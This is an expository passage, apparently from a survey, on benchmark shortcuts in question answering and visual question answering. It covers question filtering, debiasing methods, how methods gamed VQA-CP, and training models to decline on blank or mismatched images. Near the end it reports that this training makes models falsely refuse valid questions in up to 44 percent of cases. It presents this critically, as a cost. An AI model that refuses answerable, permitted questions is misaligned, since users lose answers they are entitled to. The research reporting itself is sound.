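A filter based on average accuracy is less sensitive to luck. To build MMGist, Yuan and colleagues averaged their five models' no-image accuracy on each question, then deleted yes/no questions with an average above 80 percent and other questions with an average above 50 percent. If each model guessed at random on four-option questions and always repeated its first guess, this rule would delete about 10 percent of sound questions, while B-Clean's rule would delete 76 percent. However, averaging can keep a question that one model has memorised if the other four fail.

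This step removed 9,465 of the 23,250 questions, or 40.7 percent. Further filters removed faulty questions and those that nearly all models answered correctly with the image, leaving 7,262. Average scores for 27 models fell by 20.3 percent, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98). A benchmark can therefore overstate models' abilities and still rank them in much the same order.

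### Writing new questions from the image

A dataset builder can write new questions for existing images instead of deleting flawed questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions for each of 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks. Gemini wrote one question from the image alone, one from the image and the original question, one from the image and a set of simpler questions about it, and one from all three. Each image therefore has five different questions, including the original, so a difference in accuracy between the five sets must come from the questions.

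Without the images, six open models correctly answered 2.2 to 3.9 percent of the questions written from the images and 5.2 to 8.7 percent of the original questions. The low scores on the questions written from the images are weak evidence that the change worked, since scores on the original questions were also low. Both may be low because the models often had no options to guess from and had to match a reference answer, as judged by another language model.

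The image-written questions were also much harder with the image, so the small drop without it may not mean that they depend more on the image. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.8 percent on the original questions and 10.0 percent on the image-written ones with the image, and 5.2 and 3.0 percent without it. It therefore kept about 10 percent of its score on the original questions and 30 percent on the image-written ones. Four of the other five models also kept a larger share on the image-written questions. Only Qwen3.5-9B kept less, 9 percent compared with 13 percent on the original questions. It also had the highest score of the eleven models on the image-written questions with the image, 42.0 percent.

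Human reviewers corrected the generated answers to 42.8 percent of the image-written questions, compared with 12 to 22 percent for the other three kinds. Anyone who generates questions this way should plan for people to check every answer. Singla and colleagues did not run the no-image test on the commercial models, so stronger models may be able to guess more of the answers without the image.

### Choosing a method

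How to fix a dataset depends on why a model can answer its questions without the source. The table lists a suggested change for each common fault and a test to run afterwards.

| Fault | Change to the dataset | Test to run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One answer dominates a type of question | Add a second source with a different answer, or vary the answers in the template | Train a question-only model on the new version |
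| The best-fitting phrase is always the answer | Add unanswerable questions with plausible wrong answers | Train a classifier to predict answerability from the question alone |
| Models ignore important words | Add contrast sets that change those words | Compare with edits that keep the answer |
| The options reveal the answer | Rewrite the options or ask for free answers | Train a choices-only classifier |
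| Models already know the facts | Ask about new or invented facts, or details visible only in the source | Ask the strongest current models without the source |
| A minority of questions are flawed | Delete those with a high average score on partial input | Compare with random deletion, and count what remains of each question type |

Rewriting a question is usually better than deleting it, because the benchmark then still covers the skill the question tests. A test set that reverses the answer patterns in the training data, like VQA-CP, can show how much a model relies on those patterns, but the model's score on it should appear next to its score on ordinary data.

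The final test should use a different model from the one that selected the questions. Otherwise, a low question-only score may reflect only the selection, as it could for VAD-R. People should also answer a sample of the new version with the full source, as with any set of hard items.

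## Changing the training so that the model uses the source

Researchers can also leave the shortcuts in a dataset and change the training so that the model gains less from them. They developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2020 for questions about images, and tested them on VQA-CP, whose training and test sets have different answer patterns. Scores often rose by 8 to 12 points, but later experiments showed that much of this gain did not come from better use of the image.

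### Why ordinary training favours shortcuts

Training changes a model in small steps, each meant to lower its average error on the training examples. A shortcut that answers most examples correctly lowers this error quickly, and the few examples it gets wrong then have little effect on the average.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested this explanation with pairs of items made from SQuAD, each with an easy and a hard version. In one pair, the question is when Luther graduated. The hard version's passage gives two dates, so the model has to recognise that "received his master's degree" means the same as "graduate". The easy version leaves out the sentence with the other date, so a model can find the right answer just by looking for a date.

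BiDAF, a recurrent reading model, had an F1 of 69 on hard test questions when all its training questions were hard, and 55 when 90 percent were easy. BERT also got worse at hard questions as the share of easy ones grew. When BERT trained on only one kind, it reached an F1 of 90 on the training questions after about 250 steps if they were easy and about 350 if they were hard. In mixed training, the gap between easy and hard questions widened early. With 10 percent easy questions, BiDAF's gap peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24, but with 90 percent it stayed wide.

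The easy questions may have done less harm than the drop from 69 to 55 suggests. These questions replaced hard ones, so the final model saw only about 630 hard questions instead of 6,306. A model trained on those 630 alone might also have done badly.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compared three shortcuts on SQuAD and Natural Questions: the answer's position in the passage, words shared with the question, and the type of answer. Position was the easiest to learn in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD.

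Ahmed and colleagues proved that, for questions about images, ignoring the image raises the lowest possible training loss by I(*A*; *V* | *Q*), the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose a training set asks "What colour is the banana?" about 100 photographs, of which 90 show a yellow banana and 10 a green one. The training loss is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

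- A model that considers both colours equally likely has a loss of 1 bit per question.
- A model that ignores the photograph and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.47 bits.
- A model that always recognises the colour has a loss of 0.

Learning the habit therefore reduces the loss by 0.53 bits, and learning to read the photograph removes the remaining 0.47. If more of the bananas were yellow, reading the photograph would reduce the loss by less. Adding more photographs with the same mix of colours would not change these figures. A model that reads the image still has a lower loss, but when the difference is small, training may stop before the model learns to read it.

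### Training against a bias-only model

One remedy is to train a *bias-only model*, such as a question-only network, and use its predictions to change what the main model learns. The researcher discards the bias-only model after training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe several versions, of which the simplest is a *product of experts*. During training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

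*p̂*(*a*) ∝ *p*(*a*) × *b*(*a*),

where *p* comes from the main model and *b* from the bias-only model. The training loss uses *p̂*, but only the main model's parameters change.

Suppose the bias-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, while the main model gives each 0.5. The combined probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With the usual loss, the gradient that raises the right answer's score has size 1 minus that answer's combined probability. The table shows this size for one photograph and the total for all 100.

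| | One yellow banana | One green banana | All 90 yellow | All 10 green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45 | 5 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

In ordinary training, the yellow bananas outweigh the green ones by 45 to 5, so the main model first learns to favour "yellow" for every photograph. With the product of experts, the two colours have equal total weight, so favouring one for every photograph doesn't help, and the model can lower the loss only by telling the photographs apart.

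The multiplication is justified if the cue and the rest of the input are independent for a given answer. Clark and colleagues tested how much this condition matters by adding a token to each MultiNLI hypothesis. The token indicated the right label 80 percent of the time in training but was random in testing. A model trained the ordinary way scored 69.4 percent on the test. The product of experts scored 76.3 percent, close to the 78.9 percent of a model trained with random tokens. In another version, a second token showed whether the first was reliable, and the product of experts scored only 71.9 percent. The main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution when the first token was unreliable. It then gave the label indicated by that token an average probability of 22.5 percent, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33 percent.

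Their *Learned-Mixin* method fixes this by having the main model set the bias-only model's weight for each example. It scored 75.8 percent on the second version. But the main model can also set the weight close to zero and learn the shortcut itself, so Learned-Mixin+H adds a penalty to discourage this.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar method. A question-only branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and training multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers. In the paper's example, this lowers the loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it for a green one from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more from the green one.

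*Adversarial regularisation* changes how the main model represents the question. In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) train a question-only network to predict the answer from the main model's encoding of the question, while adjusting that encoding to make the network fail. A second loss term rewards the main model, which also uses the image, for being more certain of the answer than the question-only network.

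If the pressure is too strong, the encoding loses useful information, such as the fact that a "what colour" question calls for a colour. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) gives examples of this. One model answered "beach" when the question called for an animal, and another struggled with a question where it would have helped to know that mustard is yellow.

### Gains on changed patterns and losses on ordinary data

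The table compares accuracy on VQA-CP v2 with accuracy on VQA v2, where the training and test patterns are alike. The researchers retrained the models for each dataset. UpDn is a widely used network that takes an image as a list of detected objects. The VQA v2 scores for the Learned-Mixin methods come from the comparison in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. A dash means no matching score is available.

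| Method | Main model | VQA-CP v2, before and after (%) | VQA v2, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Stacked Attention Network | 25.0 → 33.3 | 52.4 → 52.3 |
| Adversarial regularisation | UpDn | 39.7 → 41.2 | 63.5 → 62.8 |
| RUBi | Cadene and colleagues' own network | 38.5 → 47.1 | 63.1 → 61.2 |
| Product of experts | UpDn | 39.2 → 39.9 | – |
| Learned-Mixin | UpDn | 39.2 → 48.7 | – → 63.3 |
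| Learned-Mixin+H | UpDn | 39.2 → 52.1 | – → 56.4 |

The plain product of experts gained less than one point on VQA-CP. Clark and colleagues are often cited for a 12-point gain, but that came from Learned-Mixin+H. They chose the strength of its penalty by looking at test scores, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. The penalty also appears to lower scores on ordinary data, since Learned-Mixin scored about seven points higher on VQA v2 without it.

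The overall scores combine very different results for different types of answer. With adversarial regularisation, UpDn's accuracy rose from 42.3 to 65.5 percent on yes/no questions but fell from 46.1 to 35.5 percent on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. RUBi's gain came entirely from yes/no and number questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 43.2 percent. A model can do well on VQA-CP's yes/no questions just by favouring answers that were rare in training, so a gain there is poor evidence that it has started to use the image.

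Cadene and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which sampled the training questions so that the answers were equally common within each question type. It raised accuracy from 38.5 to 42.1 percent, over two fifths of RUBi's gain. They then compared their models' attention with maps of the image regions that people found relevant. With RUBi, the correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for their own network and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn. Attention weights are imperfect evidence, but these results give little sign that RUBi made the models attend to more relevant regions.

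Clark and colleagues also applied their methods to text. For SQuAD, their bias-only model chose the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question, the same shortcut that Jia and Liang's misleading sentences exploit. The main model's F1 on passages with such sentences rose from 42.5 to 47.2 with the product of experts and to 51.8 with Learned-Mixin+H. On ordinary SQuAD, it fell from 80.6 to 78.6 and 75.9, respectively. The bias-only model ignored numbers and pronouns because the misleading sentences never repeat those from the question. When the bias-only model was built without that knowledge of the test, Learned-Mixin+H reached only 48.3 on the passages with misleading sentences, and its score on ordinary SQuAD fell to 74.1.

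The trade-off was better on TriviaQA. When Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from the training set, Learned-Mixin+H raised exact-match accuracy on such questions from 41.2 to 47.8 percent and lowered it on ordinary questions by 1.5 points. On HANS, a set of inference items whose hypotheses contain only words from the premise, BERT did best with a simpler method that gave less weight to training examples the bias-only model got right. This method raised accuracy from 62.4 to 69.2 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for the product of experts.

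A method can work and still lose a little accuracy on ordinary data. Answering "yellow" out of habit is usually right on such data, so a model that drops the habit should lose some answers it got right by luck. However, these methods also reduce what the model learns from every example that the bias-only model can answer, including examples that could have taught it to read the source. Both effects can lower the overall score, which does not show how much each contributed.

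### How the methods exploited VQA-CP

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues argue that most published methods benefited from VQA-CP's reversed answer patterns, either by design or because their developers chose settings using the test set.

They made the point with two simple changes to UpDn. One discards the model's highest-scoring answer at test time and returns the second-highest. The other pairs each training question with a random image as well as the right one, and trains the model to give the correct answer a low score when the image is random. The last column of the table shows the same models' accuracy on held-out training questions, where the pattern is not reversed.

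| Change to UpDn | VQA-CP test, all (%) | Yes/no (%) | Other answers (%) | Held-out questions, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Second choice | 40.6 | 82.4 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| Random images, moderate | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| Random images, strong | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

Returning the model's second choice of answer nearly doubled accuracy on yes/no questions, although the second choice is not a better reading of the image. The strong version of the random-image method scored higher on VQA-CP than any published method in the comparison, but lost more than ten points on the held-out questions. The usual check, retraining and testing on VQA v2, would have missed most of that loss, because the method scored 57.2 percent there, compared with 59.9 percent for ordinary UpDn.

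The moderate version may have helped a little. It gained two points on questions with other answers, which are hard to guess by reversing a pattern, but lost about two on the same kind of question in the held-out set. Anyone who saw only its 12-point overall gain would greatly overestimate the improvement.

### Steering the model towards marked regions

Another group of methods uses human annotations of where the answer is in the image. HINT and SCR train UpDn so that the marked regions have the most influence on its answer. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of regions by influence differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it when an unmarked region supports the right answer more than a marked one does, or when the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one.

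Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the location of the marked regions mattered. They trained the same models with random importance scores and with the human scores reversed, so that irrelevant regions counted most.

| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 (%) | SCR, VQA-CP v2 (%) | HINT, VQA v2 (%) | SCR, VQA v2 (%) |
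|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Marked by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changed in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, training with irrelevant or random regions helped as much as training with regions marked by people. A version trained with human-marked regions and one trained with irrelevant or random regions were either both right or both wrong on about 90 percent of questions.

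Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to forgetting. On VQA-CP, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0 percent to between 70 and 76 percent, which suggests that the models had lost some of the learned patterns that hurt them on the test set. To check this, the researchers used a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The penalty contains no information about the image, yet applying it to only 1 percent of the training set raised accuracy on the test set to 48.9 percent.

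The human annotations had only a small effect on which regions the models used. Even after training with them, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones for 70 percent of HINT's correct answers and 80 percent of SCR's.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that these methods were never tested fairly. UpDn receives detected objects rather than the original image, and the detector makes many mistakes. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, training the model to rely on that region teaches it that a horse is evidence for the answer "cow". On GQA, a dataset of questions generated from detailed descriptions of photographs, the input contained everything needed for only 30 percent of the training questions.

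They added the missing information to the training inputs and tested the models on questions for which the detector had found the necessary objects. The table shows accuracy on a split with changed answer patterns. AttAlign trains the attention weights to match the annotations, and VisFIS combines several training objectives.

| Steering method | Uncorrected training (%) | Corrected training, regions matched by location (%) | Corrected training, regions matched by location and content (%) |
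|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| AttAlign | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

More accurate marking helped all four methods, which would be surprising if steering worked only by making models forget. With the most accurate marking, VisFIS also raised accuracy from 78.8 to 81.4 percent on questions with the same answer patterns as the training set. So steering can work when the input is correct. But HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues criticised, gained less than two points. Correcting the inputs without steering raised accuracy by 6.6 points, more than any steering method added. The corrections require a full description of each training image, which most datasets lack.

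### Whether debiasing removes the targeted shortcut

Because datasets can share shortcuts, *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured reliance on each shortcut directly instead of using scores from other datasets. It compared a model's accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut works with its accuracy on those where it doesn't, as Štefánik and colleagues later did. To avoid mistaking noise for reliance, it counted only the gap between the two groups' confidence intervals.

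They trained BERT on SQuAD with three methods, targeting one shortcut at a time. *Resampling* repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. *Confidence regularisation* trains the model to be less certain about examples that are easy for a bias-only model. The third method was Learned-Mixin with the penalty.

Only resampling reduced reliance on the targeted shortcut every time. Learned-Mixin reduced it most on average, but often lowered accuracy on SQuAD. On three other datasets (AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA), the average F1 fell by 0.5 points with resampling and by 5.3 with Learned-Mixin, but rose by 2.3 with confidence regularisation.

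Some models improved on other datasets while relying more on the shortcut. When Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularisation to stop BERT from choosing answers close to the question's words, its F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but its measured reliance on that shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. Someone who looked only at Natural Questions would have concluded that the method had worked as intended.

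Reducing one shortcut could also strengthen others. On average, reliance on the untargeted shortcuts rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the method. Developers should therefore measure several shortcuts before and after training. They should also report accuracy on the harder group, because a method can close the gap just by making the model worse at the easier one.

These results may be unfair to the two more complex methods. Mikula and colleagues tuned both methods using only the shortcut based on distance from the question's words, and both did best on that shortcut. The best penalty for Learned-Mixin was also very different from the one Clark and colleagues used for SQuAD. But a method that needs new settings for each shortcut is hard to use in practice, especially since both methods took about four times as long to train as ordinary BERT.

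### Teaching a model to decline

Ordinary training data contains no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the training loss does not depend on how a model responds to one. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a method that adds such cases. It has two stages:

1. Train the component that passes image information to the language model, so that the representation of a question is closer to that of its own image than to those of four wrong ones. This stage does not use the answers.
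2. Train the language model on four versions of each question: with its own image, with a blank image, with a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray), and with a wrong image from a different field. The target is the answer for the right image and a statement declining to answer for the other three.

They trained the models on 3,000 questions and tested them on another 1,000, all from the ten sets described earlier. A language model judged whether each response to a blank or wrong image treated that image as if it supported the question. The share of responses that did so fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models, from between 45.0 and 88.2 percent before training to between 2.9 and 18.1 percent after. The true rates are probably lower, because the judge flagged more responses than human annotators did.

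Wrong images from the same field were the hardest to detect. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, unsupported answers fell from 73.9 to 0.4 percent for blank images, from 23.7 to 3.5 percent for images from a different field, and from 37.5 to only 24.4 percent for images from the same field.

The method also makes models refuse some questions even when they have the right image. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in random seed, false refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent. The runs with the fewest unsupported answers had the most false refusals. One run of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3 percent of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent.

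A developer can adjust this balance after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 percent but raised unsupported answers from 6.0 to 10.3 percent. Separate filters that reject mismatched images before they reach the original model reduced unsupported answers about as well as training did. But with these filters, the original model correctly answered about 38 to 40 percent of valid questions, compared with 45 percent for the trained model.

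To find out which training examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of them, using only the second stage.

| Training examples | Unsupported, blank image (%) | Unsupported, same field (%) | Unsupported, different field (%) | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right image only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
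| Right and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right image, some unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, with only the right images, made the problem much worse. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image did not solve it either, so the model also needs examples in which the image is wrong. Wrong images picked at random worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

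Ahmed and colleagues' theorem gives little support to the method as they trained it. The theorem concerns a loss that compares how much the right image and the wrong ones raise the probability of the correct answer. Adding that loss to ordinary training would rule out any model that ignores images, if the images add some information. But the loss in stage 1 compares representations of questions and images and never uses the answer, so the theorem does not apply to it, as they acknowledge. As a check, they also trained a model with the theorem's loss, and unsupported answers stayed close to the original level.

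Stage 1 alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of unsupported answers from 45.0 to 72.6 percent. Most of the improvement seems to come from stage 2. On MMStar, which was not used in training, the original model gave unsupported answers to 38.0 percent of questions with blank or wrong images. Stage 2 alone lowered this to 7.3 percent, and both stages together lowered it to 5.2 percent.

A model that declines when the image is wrong may still not use the image when it is right. It could check that a photograph contains a banana and then answer "yellow" whatever colour the banana is. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with the right image was 47.0 percent before training and between 45.7 and 52.6 percent afterwards. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, its score rose from 56.2 to 56.7 percent, a change within sampling error. Photographs of both yellow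 and green bananas would be a better test of whether the model reads the colour.

For text, the closest equivalent is training on questions that the passage does not answer, as in SQuAD 2.0. A model trained this way can reject a random passage too easily, so a better test would use a passage on the same subject that lacks the answer, much like replacing the right X-ray with a wrong one.
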